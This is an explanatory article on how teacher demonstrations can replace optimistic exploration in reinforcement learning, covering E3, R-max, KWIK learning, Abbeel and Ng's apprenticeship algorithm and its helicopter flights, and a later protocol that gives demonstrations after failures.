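# Teacher Demonstrations as a Substitute for Optimistic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

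## Why reinforcement learners explore, and what a teacher can supply

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner tries actions, observes the results and rewards, and revises its later choices. The learner exploits what it has learned when it takes the action that has brought the most reward so far, and explores when it takes an action whose results are still uncertain. A common way to explore is optimism, which treats anything the learner has not tried as if it were excellent, so that the learner tries it.

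Trial and error can be wasteful, and on real equipment it can be dangerous. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a chemical plant, where aggressive exploration may well cause an explosion, and their own helicopter, which broke up in mid-air while a human pilot was exploring the limits of its controls. A teacher, also called a mentor, advisor or expert, can supply information that the learner would otherwise have to find by exploring. The teacher may demonstrate the task beforehand or step in while the learner works.

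### A small decision process

Theorists usually describe the learner's environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward for each state, and a probability of moving to each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.

In a simple example, a delivery cart can be in a yard, a warehouse, or a ditch between the two. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the yard, 5 in the warehouse, and 0 in the ditch. The cart can wait or drive. Waiting in the yard or the warehouse leaves it where it is. Driving from the yard takes it to the warehouse with probability 0.8 and into the ditch with probability 0.2. Driving from the warehouse, or taking either action in the ditch, returns it to the yard.

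A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the average total reward it earns. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in a run. With H = 10, a cart that starts in the yard collects eleven rewards, including the one at the start. Always waiting has a value of 11. An optimal policy is to drive whenever the cart is in the yard and wait once it reaches the warehouse, which has a value of about 48.8.

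Problems with no last step are usually handled with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Discounting gives these problems an effective horizon. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) shows that everything after step T adds at most ε to a policy's value once T reaches (1/(1−γ))·ln(Rmax/(ε(1−γ))), where Rmax is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 5 and ε = 0.5, that comes to 47 steps.

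The learner does not know the true probabilities, so it builds a model, which is an estimate of how actions change the state and what reward they bring. The model is often just a table of counts. If eight out of ten drives reached the warehouse, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.8. Finding the best policy for a given model is a routine calculation that works backwards from the last step, but collecting data that make the model accurate is hard.

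### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A greedy policy is the one that looks best under the current model, with no bonus for trying unknown things. Suppose the cart's learner tries each action once in the yard and is greedy from then on. There is a one-in-five chance that its single drive ends in the ditch. If it does, the model predicts that driving always ends in the ditch, so the greedy policy is to wait. Waiting produces no data about driving, so the learner never corrects its error. The cart earns 11 instead of 48.8 on every later run.

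The same failure occurs in MDPs with a single state, called multi-armed bandits after the slot machine. For example, one arm might give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. If the learner tries each arm once, there is a 5% chance that the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. A greedy learner then never tries the better arm again, because that arm's average stays at 0 while the worse arm's average remains above 0. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with the optimal policy, grows linearly, by 0.4 per step on average.

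In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this happens for any finite set of possible reward functions. It depends on whether there is what they call a decoy, a false reward function that the learner cannot rule out beforehand. The decoy's best action is actually inferior, but the decoy is correct about that action's reward. If a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each action has some chance of settling permanently on the decoy's best action. Without one, greedy learning succeeds, but so does almost any sensible algorithm. Their result extends to reinforcement learning in episodes. The cart's false model works in the same way, since it is correct about waiting and the cart only waits.

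Greedy learning can work well when the only unknown is randomness that actions cannot affect. In stock control, for example, a shop sees the day's demand whatever quantity it ordered, so it can use each day's data to evaluate every ordering policy. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* that a greedy learner's regret on such problems grows only about as fast as √K over K episodes. They also prove that if the effects of actions or the rewards are unknown, every purely greedy algorithm has linear regret on some tabular MDP. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) offers a milder remedy, which keeps the greedy rule but requires more evidence before the learner abandons an option. This lowers the chance of an early wrong commitment but slows progress when the option really is bad.

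### E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh's E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") was the first algorithm proven to become near-optimal in an unknown MDP in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. In an unfamiliar state, the learner takes the action it has tried least there. After a fixed number of visits, the state counts as known. The learner models only the known states, and any transition out of this set leads to a single absorbing state that represents all the other states.

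Whenever the learner arrives in a known state, it computes two policies. The first earns the most reward when the absorbing state gives no reward. The second, used for exploring, is the most likely to reach the absorbing state within T steps. Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit" Lemma guarantees that at least one of these is useful. If no policy confined to the known states comes within α of the best possible return, the optimal policy must earn at least α from runs that leave those states. A run can earn at most G, so the optimal policy leaves with probability at least α/G, and the learner can find a policy that leaves at least as often. Each departure adds a visit to an unknown state, and only a limited number of such visits can occur before every state is known.

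*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) merges the two calculations into one. The learner starts with a model in which every action in every state gives a reward of Rmax and leads to a fictitious state that gives Rmax forever. It follows the best policy for that model, with no separate decision to explore. Once it has taken an action in a state often enough, it replaces the model's initial assumptions about that pair with the observed frequencies. This kind of optimism was already a familiar technique, and Brafman and Tennenholtz gave a formal justification for it.

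The proof compares the fictitious model with the real world. Values in the model are never too low, so the model's best policy has a value there at least as high as the true optimum. The model and the world differ only on runs that meet an unknown pair, and on such a run the average reward per step can differ by at most Rmax. So if the chance of meeting an unknown pair within T steps is below α/Rmax, the policy earns within α of the optimum in the real world. Otherwise, the learner has at least an α/Rmax chance of reaching an unknown pair and learning something. With Rmax = 5 and α = 0.5, every stretch of T steps is either near-optimal or has at least a 10% chance of reaching an unknown pair.

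Optimism lets the cart recover from an unlucky first drive. After one drive into the ditch, the pair "yard, drive" is still unknown, so the model still assigns it a reward of 5 a step and the cart drives again. A hundred drives would put the estimate close to 0.8, but the proof requires far more. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula for the number of visits contains the term (4·N·T·Rmax/ε)³, where N is the number of states. For three states, T = 10, Rmax = 5 and ε = 0.5, it requires 1,728,000,001 visits to each pair. Kearns and Singh concede that their bounds are also far too large for practical use. Both papers did establish that the amount of exploration needed grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem.

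Neither guarantee prevents a learner from making irreversible mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz measure a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state, and they consider their results interesting mainly when every state stays reachable from every other. If the cart could never leave the ditch, the ditch would be the worst starting state, every policy would score 0, and a cart stuck there would satisfy the theorem. With discounted rewards, Kearns and Singh's guarantee applies to the state where the learner ends up, regardless of what it lost on the way there.

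### Learners that know what they know

E3 and R-max share a component that distinguishes accurate estimates from unreliable ones. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) isolated that component and gave it a definition, called KWIK, in which the learner is a predictor.

1. The learner and the environment both know the class of possible target functions, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment, acting as an adversary, picks the target function from that class.
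2. At each step the adversary picks an input. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
3. Every prediction must lie within ε of the true output. One worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
4. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the output, possibly with noise. The total number of such answers must stay below a bound, ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the function class.

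The analysis assumes an adversary chooses the inputs because a reinforcement learner's own behaviour determines which states it meets next, so the inputs follow no fixed distribution. A guarantee that holds for any sequence of inputs also holds for the sequence the learner generates. A mistake-bound learner, by contrast, must always predict, and the bound limits how many of its predictions can be wrong.

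The simplest KWIK learner is a table. The cart has three states and two actions, so the table has six state-action pairs. Suppose the learner knows the two possible next states for each pair but not their probabilities. It answers "I don't know" about a pair until it has seen that pair m times, and then predicts the observed frequency. Li and colleagues' analysis of a biased coin shows that m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) is enough. With ε = 0.1 and an overall δ of 0.05 split evenly over the six pairs, m = 275. The learner therefore answers "I don't know" at most 275 times for each pair, however often the adversary asks about it, and at most 6 × 275 = 1,650 times in total.

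Optimistic exploration does not require a table. Li and colleagues describe a traveller who repeatedly crosses a network where the cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, but the weights are unknown. The traveller first takes the path with the fewest links, which costs 13. Ordinary regression then fits plausible weights that put the cost of another path at 14, so the traveller always takes the first path, even though the other actually costs 12. A KWIK learner instead checks whether the links it has seen determine the cost of a new link. If they do not, it outputs "I don't know", and the traveller provisionally sets that cost to zero and tries the link. With d features and no noise, this traveller takes a wrong path at most d times, whatever the size of the network.

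One substitution turns a KWIK predictor into an efficient explorer. Wherever the predictor outputs "I don't know", the planner uses the maximal reward, and everywhere else it uses the prediction. The learner follows the best policy for the resulting model. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's argument, each stretch of T steps is then either near-optimal or has a fair chance of reaching a state-action pair for which the predictor outputs "I don't know". The KWIK bound limits how often the predictor can do so, and therefore the number of poor stretches. R-max is this construction with a table as its predictor.

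### Where a model has to be accurate

A model with small errors everywhere gives nearly correct values for every policy. Kearns and Singh proved a result of this kind, the Simulation Lemma. Abbeel and Ng's version asks for less. Take two MDPs, the real one and the model, that differ only in their transition probabilities. Suppose that on some set of state-action pairs the model's next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose also that a policy, run in the real MDP, strays outside this set during a run with probability at most η. The policy's value in the model then differs from its true value by at most

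H²·ε·Rmax + η·H·Rmax.

For the cart, with H = 10 and Rmax = 5, let ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01. Each term is then 0.5, so the model's value is off by at most 1, which is small compared with the best value of 48.8. With ε = 0.1, as in the table example, the first term would be 50, which is useless as a bound because no run can earn more than 51. Reaching ε = 0.001 requires about 2.7 million observations of each pair, because the number of observations needed grows with 1/ε².

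The two terms come from comparing runs of the policy in the world and in the model, side by side. At each of the H steps inside the accurate set, the two runs diverge with probability at most ε, and once they diverge, their total rewards can differ by at most H·Rmax. This gives one term, H·ε times H·Rmax. Runs leave the set with probability at most η, and their total rewards can also differ by at most H·Rmax, which gives the other term, η·H·Rmax.

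This account leaves out state-action pairs that the policy never visits. A model can therefore be entirely wrong about driving and still give the exact value of waiting in the yard, 11. Similarly, the stuck learner's model is perfect for the policy it follows but wrong about a better one. The learner lacks coverage, which means data on the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

### Three kinds of help from a teacher

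A teacher who knows the way to the warehouse can provide that coverage. Each demonstration produces a trace, which records the states, actions and rewards along a run. After enough traces, including some with the ditch, the teacher's policy has a value of about 48.8 under the learner's model. A greedy learner with this model will therefore not choose to wait, which has a value of 11. The traces need not show what happens when a cart drives out of the warehouse, because the teacher's policy never takes that action.

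The teacher can give all the demonstrations at the start, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The learner then doesn't have to measure its own uncertainty, but the teacher has to demonstrate enough without knowing what the learner will later need.

Alternatively, the teacher can watch and add a trace whenever the learner fails, meaning that it does worse than the teacher would have. The teacher then helps only where the learner has shown a need. Because the learner has to fail first, this suits tasks in which failure is acceptable. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison started from a framework that relies on the teacher's demonstrations and doesn't need to explore.

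Alternatively, the learner can query the teacher, asking it to show or take the action in the current state. When an R-max learner would experiment because it doesn't know what will happen, this learner asks the teacher first, before any harm is done. Asking first is crucial in environments with traps, which are states from which the learner can never recover lost long-run reward. This approach requires the learner to recognize reliably when it doesn't know something, and the teacher to remain available.

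All three kinds of help differ from a better-known use of demonstrations, inferring an unknown reward function from what the teacher does. Abbeel and Ng studied that problem in 2004, assuming that the effects of actions were known. Their 2005 paper instead assumes that the reward is known and the learner must find out what its actions do. Someone watching the cart's teacher to infer the reward would conclude that the warehouse is worth more than the yard. An observer who already knew the rewards would instead learn that driving reaches the warehouse four times in five.

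## 2005: a demonstration followed by greedy trials

E3 and R-max both steer the learner towards parts of the environment it has modelled badly. Abbeel and Ng did not believe E3 was practical for robots, though they did not dispute the proofs. E3 keeps running exploration policies until its model is accurate for every state it can reach, and a helicopter can reach states in which it crashes. R-max's early policies also tend to be exploratory.

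The mid-air break-up was the first crash in their helicopter work. The human pilot had been moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain destroyed the rotor head. The accident is evidence that gathering data at these extremes is risky, whether a person or an algorithm does it. An E3 learner would seek out the same extremes because ordinary flying produces little data about them.

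Abbeel and Ng proposed that, after an initial demonstration, the learner run only greedy policies, which they call exploitation policies. They expected this to be easier to accept wherever experiments take time and money. An engineer can tell a client that the next trial will be the best attempt so far, rather than another experiment to gather data.

Control engineers were already doing something similar by hand. They built a simulator from data and designed a controller that worked in it. If the controller failed on the real machine, they adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure. Schaal and Atkeson in 1994, and Smart and Kaelbling in 2000, had shown that learning is much faster when it starts from a teacher's data, but they had no formal guarantees. Abbeel and Ng set out to prove when such a procedure leads to a good policy.

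### The five steps

The learner knows the states, the actions, the horizon H, the distribution of starting states and the reward function, but not the transition probabilities. The teacher follows a fixed policy, which need not be good. A trial is one run of H steps from a starting state.

The algorithm has three settings. The tolerance α is how far below the teacher's value the final policy may fall. N_T is the number of trials the teacher performs, and k1 is the number of trials the learner uses to test each policy.

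1. The teacher performs N_T trials. The learner saves the traces and averages their total rewards to estimate the value of the teacher's policy.
2. The learner fits a model to all the traces saved so far. In a finite MDP, the model consists of the observed frequencies.
3. The learner computes a policy whose value in the model is within α/8 of the best possible.
4. The learner runs this policy for k1 trials on the real system, saves the traces and averages the total rewards.
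5. If this average is at least the teacher's estimated value minus α/2, the learner returns the policy and stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

Suppose the delivery cart's yard also has a back gate that the teacher never uses. The traces contain no data on the gate, so the model's initial estimate of where it leads is a guess. If the guess is that it leads straight to the warehouse, going through the gate has a value of 51 in the model, compared with about 48.8 for driving as the teacher does, so the greedy policy goes through the gate. The gate actually always leads to the ditch, and the cart earns 6 in each trial.

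That is far below the teacher's value, so the learner refits the model. In the new traces, the gate leads to the ditch every time. The next greedy policy drives like the teacher and passes the test, so the algorithm stops.

### The theorem

Abbeel and Ng's main theorem concerns the returned policy and the number of rounds, where a round is one pass through steps 2 to 5. With probability at least 1 − δ:

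- the returned policy's value is at least the teacher's value minus α, and
- the number of rounds is at most polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, H, Rmax, and the numbers of states and actions, |S| and |A|.

Both hold as long as N_T and k1 are large enough, and "large enough" is also polynomial in these quantities.

The guarantee on value follows almost directly from the stopping rule. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of trials needed to bring each estimated value within α/16 of the true value. A policy that passes the test is then at most α/2 + α/16 + α/16 = 5α/8 worse than the teacher's, which is within the tolerance.

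Showing that the algorithm stops is harder, because a learner could in principle keep producing policies indefinitely that do well in the model but fail in reality.

### The proof for a finite MDP

The proof begins with the model's accuracy on the teacher's policy. A state-action pair is common if a teacher's trial includes it with probability at least η/(|S||A|), for some small η. There are at most |S||A| uncommon pairs, so a trial includes at least one of them with probability at most η. Given enough trials, the learner observes every common pair often enough to bring its estimated next-state probabilities within ε of the true ones. The Simulation Lemma then bounds the error in the teacher's value under the model. Abbeel and Ng choose ε = α/(16H²Rmax) and η = α/(16HRmax), which makes each of the bound's two terms α/16, so the error is at most α/8.

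The model has to remain this accurate in every later round, after the learner has added data from its own failed trials. In a table this is not hard to ensure. Only observations of a pair affect the estimate for that pair, and each observation is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, whatever policy brought the learner there. Abbeel and Ng use a form of Hoeffding's inequality that covers all larger samples at once. If there are k possible next states, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate stays within ε once the number of observations reaches

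(k²/(4ε²))·ln(k²/(δε)).

When the learner plans in the model, it could choose the teacher's policy. The value in the model of the greedy policy it chooses is therefore at most α/8 below that of the teacher's policy, and at most α/4 below the teacher's true value.

Suppose the greedy policy fails its test, meaning that its measured value is more than α/2 below the teacher's. After allowing for both measurement errors, its true value is more than 3α/8 below the teacher's, and the model must have overestimated it by more than α/8. For example, if the teacher's true value is 8 and α = 1, the model gives the greedy policy a value of at least 7.75, but its true value is below 7.625, so the model overestimates it by more than 0.125.

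An overestimate this large is possible only if the policy visits badly modelled pairs. If each trial had at least a 1 − α/(16HRmax) chance of staying among pairs modelled to within ε, the Simulation Lemma would limit the error to α/8. So each trial of a failing policy has at least an α/(16HRmax) chance of visiting a badly modelled pair. With H = 10, Rmax = 1 and α = 1, that chance is at least 1 in 160.

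Each such visit adds an observation, and after a fixed number of observations the pair's estimate is accurate and stays accurate. There are only |S||A| pairs, so after enough failing policies every pair's estimate would be accurate and no policy could fail. The number of rounds is therefore limited.

Kearns and Singh's "Explore or Exploit" argument has the same structure, but their learner needs exploration policies because the known part of the environment may not contain a good policy. After a demonstration, the known part always contains the teacher's policy, and the model's estimate of that policy's value is nearly correct.

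### Linear dynamics

A helicopter's state consists of positions, velocities and angles, so no finite table can list all the possibilities. For systems like this, Abbeel and Ng assume that the state changes according to

x(t+1) = Aφ(x(t)) + Bu(t) + w(t).

Here x is the state, u is the control input, and w is Gaussian noise with a known variance σ². The learner also knows the function φ, which converts the state into features and may be nonlinear. It estimates the matrices A and B by regularized linear regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

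The rows of a table can be estimated separately, but in regression every observation affects the same coefficients. Data from failed trials could therefore make the model worse on the states that the teacher visits. These data are also hard to describe statistically, because each policy depends on the errors of earlier models. Abbeel and Ng therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses every state and input after the demonstration. The adversary can base each choice on everything that has happened so far but cannot control the noise.

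Let θ* be the true value of one row of the coefficients, and let θ be a rival that often predicts badly on the teacher's trials. At any data point, let d be the difference between their predictions and w be the noise. The squared error is w² for θ* and (d + w)² for θ. The rival's relative loss is the difference between these errors, d² + 2dw. Because the noise averages zero, the expected relative loss is d², which is never negative.

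On the teacher's data, d is often large, so the rival's total loss exceeds that of the true coefficients by a margin that grows in proportion to N_T. To prove this, Abbeel and Ng subtract the expected relative losses from the actual ones. The running sum of the differences is a martingale, a sequence whose next value equals its current value on average. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a sequence is likely to move from its starting value, even though the data points are not independent.

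The rival could still win if the adversary's data reversed this margin. Let Z be the sum of the rival's relative losses on the later data. Each new data point multiplies exp(−Z/(2σ²)) by exp(−(d² + 2dw)/(2σ²)). For Gaussian noise, this factor averages exactly 1 whatever d the adversary chooses, so exp(−Z/(2σ²)) is also a martingale. Because it starts at 1 and is never negative, its chance of ever reaching L is at most 1/L.

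The rival overcomes a margin of a only if Z falls to −a, at which point the quantity equals exp(a/(2σ²)). The chance that this ever happens is at most exp(−a/(2σ²)), which is less than 1 in 20,000 when σ = 1 and a = 20. Since the margin grows with N_T, a long enough demonstration makes the chance negligible, however much data the adversary adds. A covering argument extends the result to all bad coefficients at once by using a finite grid of rivals to represent the infinitely many possible ones.

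The limit on failed rounds also needs a different proof, because the algorithm can keep visiting new states indefinitely. Building on Kakade and Ng's regression results, Abbeel and Ng show that the number of large prediction errors over N rounds grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors. But failing policies must produce such errors at a steady rate, so the number must also grow in proportion to N. Both can be true only up to some value of N, so the algorithm must stop before N exceeds it. The resulting bound on N is polynomial in the dimensions of the state and the input and in the size of the matrices A and B.

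### What the bounds come to

Abbeel and Ng give explicit formulas for finite MDPs. The values below are for a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions, H = 10, Rmax = 1, α = 1 and δ = 0.05. The best possible total reward is 11, so a tolerance of α = 1 is fairly loose.

| Quantity | Sufficient number, or upper limit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's trials, N_T | (4096·\|S\|³·\|A\|·H⁵·Rmax³/α³) · ln(256·H²·Rmax·\|S\|³·\|A\|/(δα)) | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
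| Rounds, N_max | (32·H·Rmax/α) · [ln(4/δ) + (64·H⁴·Rmax²·\|S\|³·\|A\|/α²) · ln(64·H²·Rmax·\|S\|³·\|A\|/(αδ))] | 7.9 × 10¹² |
| Test trials per round, k1 | (128·H²·Rmax²/α²) · ln(8·N_max/δ) | 445,000 |

In the formula for N_T, the factor before the logarithm is 8.192 × 10¹¹ and the logarithm is about 20.7, so N_T is about 1.7 × 10¹³ trials. At one trial per second, the teacher would need about 540,000 years.

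Two requirements account for most of this. The model's next-state probabilities must be within 1/1600 of the true ones, which takes over a billion observations of each common pair, and the rarest common pairs appear in one in every 3,200 of the teacher's trials. Multiplying these two numbers gives about 4 × 10¹², and allowances for bad luck and for simplifying the formula bring it to 1.7 × 10¹³. The limit on rounds is also loose, because for each round the formula uses the chance that a single trial reaches a badly modelled pair, although each round has k1 trials.

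Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of states multiplies N_T by 8, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 32. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so it eventually exceeds the bound on N_T. Two actions over 10 steps give only 1,024 sequences, and with the other values unchanged, the number of sequences first exceeds the bound at a horizon of 57. The theorem therefore shows how the requirement grows, but it can't be used to decide how long a pilot should fly.

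It also does not prove that a teacher reduces the total data needed. The limit on rounds still allows enough visits to estimate every pair accurately, including pairs that neither the teacher nor a good policy would need.

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, described a much larger potential saving in a 2005 blog post about the paper, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*. If a task requires one particular sequence of actions, a novice might memorize it after a single demonstration, whereas finding it by accident could take experience exponential in the sequence's length.

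This comparison is with discovering the sequence by accident. R-max also finds the sequence in polynomial time if each correct step leads to a new state, so that the number of states equals the length of the sequence. A demonstration has a greater advantage when the number of states is exponential, because R-max's bound grows with that number. Abbeel and Ng's bound for finite MDPs also grows with it, so this advantage does not follow from their theorem.

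Langford also objected that step 3 computes an approximate policy from an approximate model, when a general principle in machine learning is to avoid "double approximation". He asked whether fitting the model and choosing the policy could be a single step that would learn faster or better. The two approximations do little harm in the proof, because the planning error and the model error, each α/8, only add. But planning tends to select for errors in the model, because the policy with the highest estimated value among many is often one whose value the model overestimates, as with the cart's back gate.

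### How much exploration remains

Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm has no explicit exploration, and the learner never chooses an action in order to gain information. But it still explores in practice, as the cart did when it went through the back gate. The proof works only because failing policies visit badly modelled state-action pairs. A policy that avoided those pairs would pass the algorithm's test.

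An R-max learner would also have tried the gate, because it treats everything unknown as excellent. Abbeel and Ng's learner tried it only because its initial guess happened to be favourable. Their proof holds for any initial guess about state-action pairs missing from the traces, so this guess determines how much the learner explores. If the model treats every unseen pair as excellent, the learner behaves like R-max starting with the teacher's data, and if it treats them all as worthless, the learner stays close to what the teacher did.

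A cautious guess can also reduce the learner's reward. If the back gate led straight to the warehouse, a learner that assumed otherwise would never find out, and it would earn 48.8 instead of 51. The theorem would still hold, because its guarantee is relative to the teacher, not the optimal policy. With a teacher who always waited in the yard, a learner could stop after one round with a value of 11.

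The algorithm does not rule out crashes. In an MDP, a crash is a state from which the rest of the trial earns little reward. A greedy policy avoids a crash only if the model predicts it, and a skilled pilot's traces may contain no crashes for the model to learn from. The algorithm also finishes all k1 test trials before it refits the model, so even though an engineer would stop the test after the first crash, the cart would enter the ditch on its first trip through the gate and again in every remaining trial.

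Abbeel and Ng base their case for safety on experience. They write that greedy policies tend to be more benign in practice, and that none of the many dozens they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had before the crash. This is reassuring evidence of how greedy policies typically behave on one kind of machine when the learner already has a reasonable model. It does not establish a limit on how badly a greedy policy can fail when its model is wrong.

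The analysis also assumes that every trial begins from a fresh starting state, so after a crash, someone has to provide a working helicopter before the next trial. Without resets, a single failed trial could leave the learner permanently stuck and unable to apply what it had learned.

### Demonstrations by a poor teacher

The theorem compares the learner with the teacher, but according to a footnote in the paper, the proof does not require a good teacher. It only requires the initial model to be accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are enough, and so are entirely bad demonstrations if together they visit the good parts of the state space.

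Suppose a teacher in the original cart example, without the back gate, chooses at random between waiting and driving on every step. This teacher earns only about 27 per trial because it keeps leaving the warehouse, but its traces include many drives from the yard and many waits in the warehouse. After enough traces, the learner's model is accurate for the optimal policy, and the greedy policy earns about 48.8 in its first test. A teacher who always waits in the yard earns 11, and its traces give the learner no information about how to do better.

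The stopping rule is more sensitive to a weak teacher than the rest of the proof, because it compares each greedy policy with the teacher's measured performance. If the random teacher's traces left some errors in the model, a greedy policy that earned 30 would pass, although a much better one was available. To guarantee the better result, the learner would need a higher target, which it cannot measure from the traces.

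### The helicopter flights

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used this procedure on a radio-controlled helicopter about 1.4 metres long. It became the first to fly these four manoeuvres autonomously: a forward flip and a sideways roll at low speed, and two "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, steeply pitched, with either its tail or its nose towards the centre.

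For the flip and the roll, the pilot flew for five minutes and moved each of the four controls back and forth at a range of frequencies. The first model was accurate enough that the team needed no more data. For the funnels, the pilot also demonstrated the manoeuvre itself, but the first controllers flew poorly and the team needed two more rounds of data collection. The team reports never needing more than three rounds. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter's typical error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading over twelve circuits. Expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits at most.

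The contrast with trillions of rounds is partly due to the model, which predicts accelerations from a small number of coefficients, so five minutes of flight provide plenty of data for each. The pilot never turned the helicopter upside down during those five minutes, because its sensors were less accurate in that position. The model could still predict a flip because it has knowledge of physics built in. It describes forces relative to the helicopter's body, after subtracting gravity, and those forces do not depend on which way up the helicopter is.

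Abbeel and Ng's theorem assumes the reward function is given, but for these flights the team adjusted a 24-component reward by hand, using a recording of the pilot's flying as a guide. When the first flip controller oscillated in the air, they increased the penalty for rapid changes in the controls. Their planning method, differential dynamic programming, repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem and is not guaranteed to come within α/8 of the best policy.

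A single set of coefficients was not enough for harder aerobatics. The model described the helicopter with 12 numbers for its position, orientation and motion, but left out the surrounding airflow, which strongly affects how it flies. In some manoeuvres, the predicted vertical acceleration was wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity.

*Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) dealt with this by fitting a separate model to each moment of a manoeuvre. The algorithm lines up several imperfect demonstrations in time and infers the path that the pilot was trying to fly. It then fits each local model mainly to data from within a second or two of the same point on that path. The helicopter flew the first autonomous loops and "tic-tocs", as well as a complete airshow, and outperformed the pilot's demonstrations in every case. Stanford's project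 page describes a tic-toc as a manoeuvre in which the helicopter points its tail down and swings back and forth like a metronome.

Here the demonstrations provided a target as well as data. The team had tried many times to specify a path for the tic-toc by hand, and every attempt to fly one failed. The learned path worked on the first flight. The reward penalized any departure from this path, so there was little incentive for the greedy policies to visit states far from the traces, although the theorem allows them to range much more widely.

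*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the procedure in its final form. The pilot first flies for 20 minutes to provide data for a general model used for every manoeuvre. For each new manoeuvre, the pilot then gives about ten demonstrations, and the team typically keeps the best five. The helicopter attempts the manoeuvre, and if it does not perform well enough, the team adds the flight data to the model and tries again. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

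On its first autonomous attempt at one airshow, the helicopter was typically 3.29 metres from the intended path. Repeated rounds of refitting the model with data from the helicopter's own flights reduced this to 1.75 metres.

The team also taught the helicopter autorotation, which is landing with the engine off while air rushing through the rotor keeps the rotor spinning. The pilot provided ten minutes of demonstrations, along with data from powered flight. All 25 autonomous landings were gentle and caused no damage. In "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis at about 320 degrees per second. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips for chaos, and the team redesigned the controller to treat the spin separately.

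Throughout these flights, the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter, and letting go returned control to the pilot. The five-step algorithm does not include this protection. The flights tested greedy policies with a teacher ready to take over, so they provide little evidence about how those policies would have performed without one.

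The proof also assumes that some setting of the model's coefficients is exactly right, which Abbeel and colleagues consider highly unlikely for a helicopter. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng had already proposed a method for inaccurate models in 2006. It uses the model only to find small changes to a policy, then tests them in real trials.

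## 2010: demonstrations given whenever the learner falls short

Abbeel and Ng's teacher gives every demonstration before the learner's first attempt. In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010) instead have the learner try the task first, and the teacher demonstrates it only after an attempt that falls short of the teacher's own standard. They also proved that on some tasks a polynomial number of traces can replace an exponential amount of trial and error, which the 2005 theorem had left open.

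### The protocol

The learner starts knowing the states, the actions, the discount factor and a limit of H steps per episode. Each episode has three stages.

1. The environment provides a start state, s0.
2. The learner acts until the episode ends or it has taken H steps, and observes every state and reward on the way.
3. If the teacher believes that its own policy would have done better, it gives the learner a trace that begins at the same s0.

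The teacher's trace begins at s0 even if the learner made its mistake much later, and it does not have to pass through the state where the mistake happened. For instance, after the delivery cart's failed trip through the back gate, the teacher would show a drive along the usual route, which contains no information about the gate. The learner has to learn about the gate from its own failed trip, so it uses both runs as data.

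Walsh and colleagues leave the teacher's criterion open. In their experiments, the teacher gave a trace if the learner's action a at any step, in state s, satisfied

Q_T(s, a) < Q_T(s, π_T(s)) − ε.

Here π_T is the teacher's policy, and Q_T(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π_T. The teacher therefore gives a demonstration if even one of the learner's actions is worse than the teacher's choice by more than ε.

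A learner can become better than its teacher, and further traces should not then count against it. Walsh and colleagues call a trace valid only if

V_T(s0) − ε > V_L(s0),

where V_T and V_L are the true values of the teacher's and the learner's policies. If the cart's teacher earns 48.8 and ε = 1, a trace is valid when the learner's policy earns less than 47.8. A cart that has found a shortcut worth 51 can receive any number of further traces, and none of them will be valid.

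The two tests do not always agree, because discounting reduces the effect of a late mistake on the value at s0. With γ = 0.9, an action that loses 1 unit of value after ten steps lowers that value by only about 0.35. If ε = 0.5, a teacher who checks each action gives a trace, but the trace is not valid. Walsh and colleagues' claim that an optimal teacher gives only valid traces therefore holds for a teacher who compares whole episodes, but not for one who checks each action.

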